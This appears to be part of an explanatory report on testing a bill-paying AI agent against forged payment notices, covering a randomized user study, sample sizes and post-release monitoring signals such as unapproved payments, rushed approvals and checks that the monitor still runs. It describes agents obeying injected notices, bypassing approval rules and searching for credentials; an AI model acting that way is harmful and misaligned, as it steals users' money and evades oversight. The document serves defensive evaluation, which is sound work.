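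Each participant could receive a budget in a simulated bank, pay ten household bills a month for three months, and keep part of whatever is left, so that a theft would cost them money. One forged notice and one genuine notice would appear on different random dates. Participants should agree in advance to a study that may include misleading pages, and the team should explain the attack afterwards and repay any loss.

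The team can randomly assign participants to different versions of the product:

- The agent obeys the notice without asking.
- The agent asks a short question, such as "Add the new payee and pay the bill?"
- The agent asks the full question, with the account details supplied by the application.
- The agent stops and reports that it can't verify the notice.

The first version provides the baseline that Operator's 90% claim lacks. The difference in stolen money between it and the other versions shows how much theft the pauses prevent. The team should also count late fees, wrongly refused payments and the time people spend answering, because people may be unwilling to use the safest version.

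The team needs about 390 participants for each version to reliably detect a fall in harmful approvals from 50% to 40%. With 100 per version, it could detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points. A small company could start with 100 per version, since an effective question should make a large difference. Showing each participant more forged notices would save money, but people who have seen one attack will look out for the next.

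### Warning signs after release

After release, the developer no longer knows which requests are harmful, so the overall approval rate says little. Some other records are more useful.

The clearest warning is a payment to a new account with no recorded approval from the user. There should be none, and a single case means that either the agent or the application has bypassed the rule. Reports of stolen money are just as serious but arrive late. When one comes in, the developer should find out whether the agent asked the user, how it worded the question and how long the user took to answer.

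Answer times can reveal rubber-stamping before anyone loses money. A person can't read a 130-word question in two seconds. If most people answer that quickly, the question isn't working as a check, even if every approval so far has been correct. A rise in users turning off approvals is another early sign, especially after a change that made the agent ask more often.

If alarms suddenly fall, there may be fewer attacks, or the monitor may have stopped running. A developer can check whether it is still running by regularly showing the system a known, harmless imitation of an attack. Companies already test their staff in a similar way with fake phishing emails, and users who agree could occasionally receive a test question that they should refuse.

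Evaluators should break down averages by type of action. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but more flags for searching for credentials. A bill-paying agent could likewise become safer overall while getting worse at protecting the customer's data.

Whenever the model, the confirmation policy or the monitor changes, the developer should run both the old and new versions on the same full set of matched pages. If the test has also changed, the old version's published score is no longer a fair comparison.
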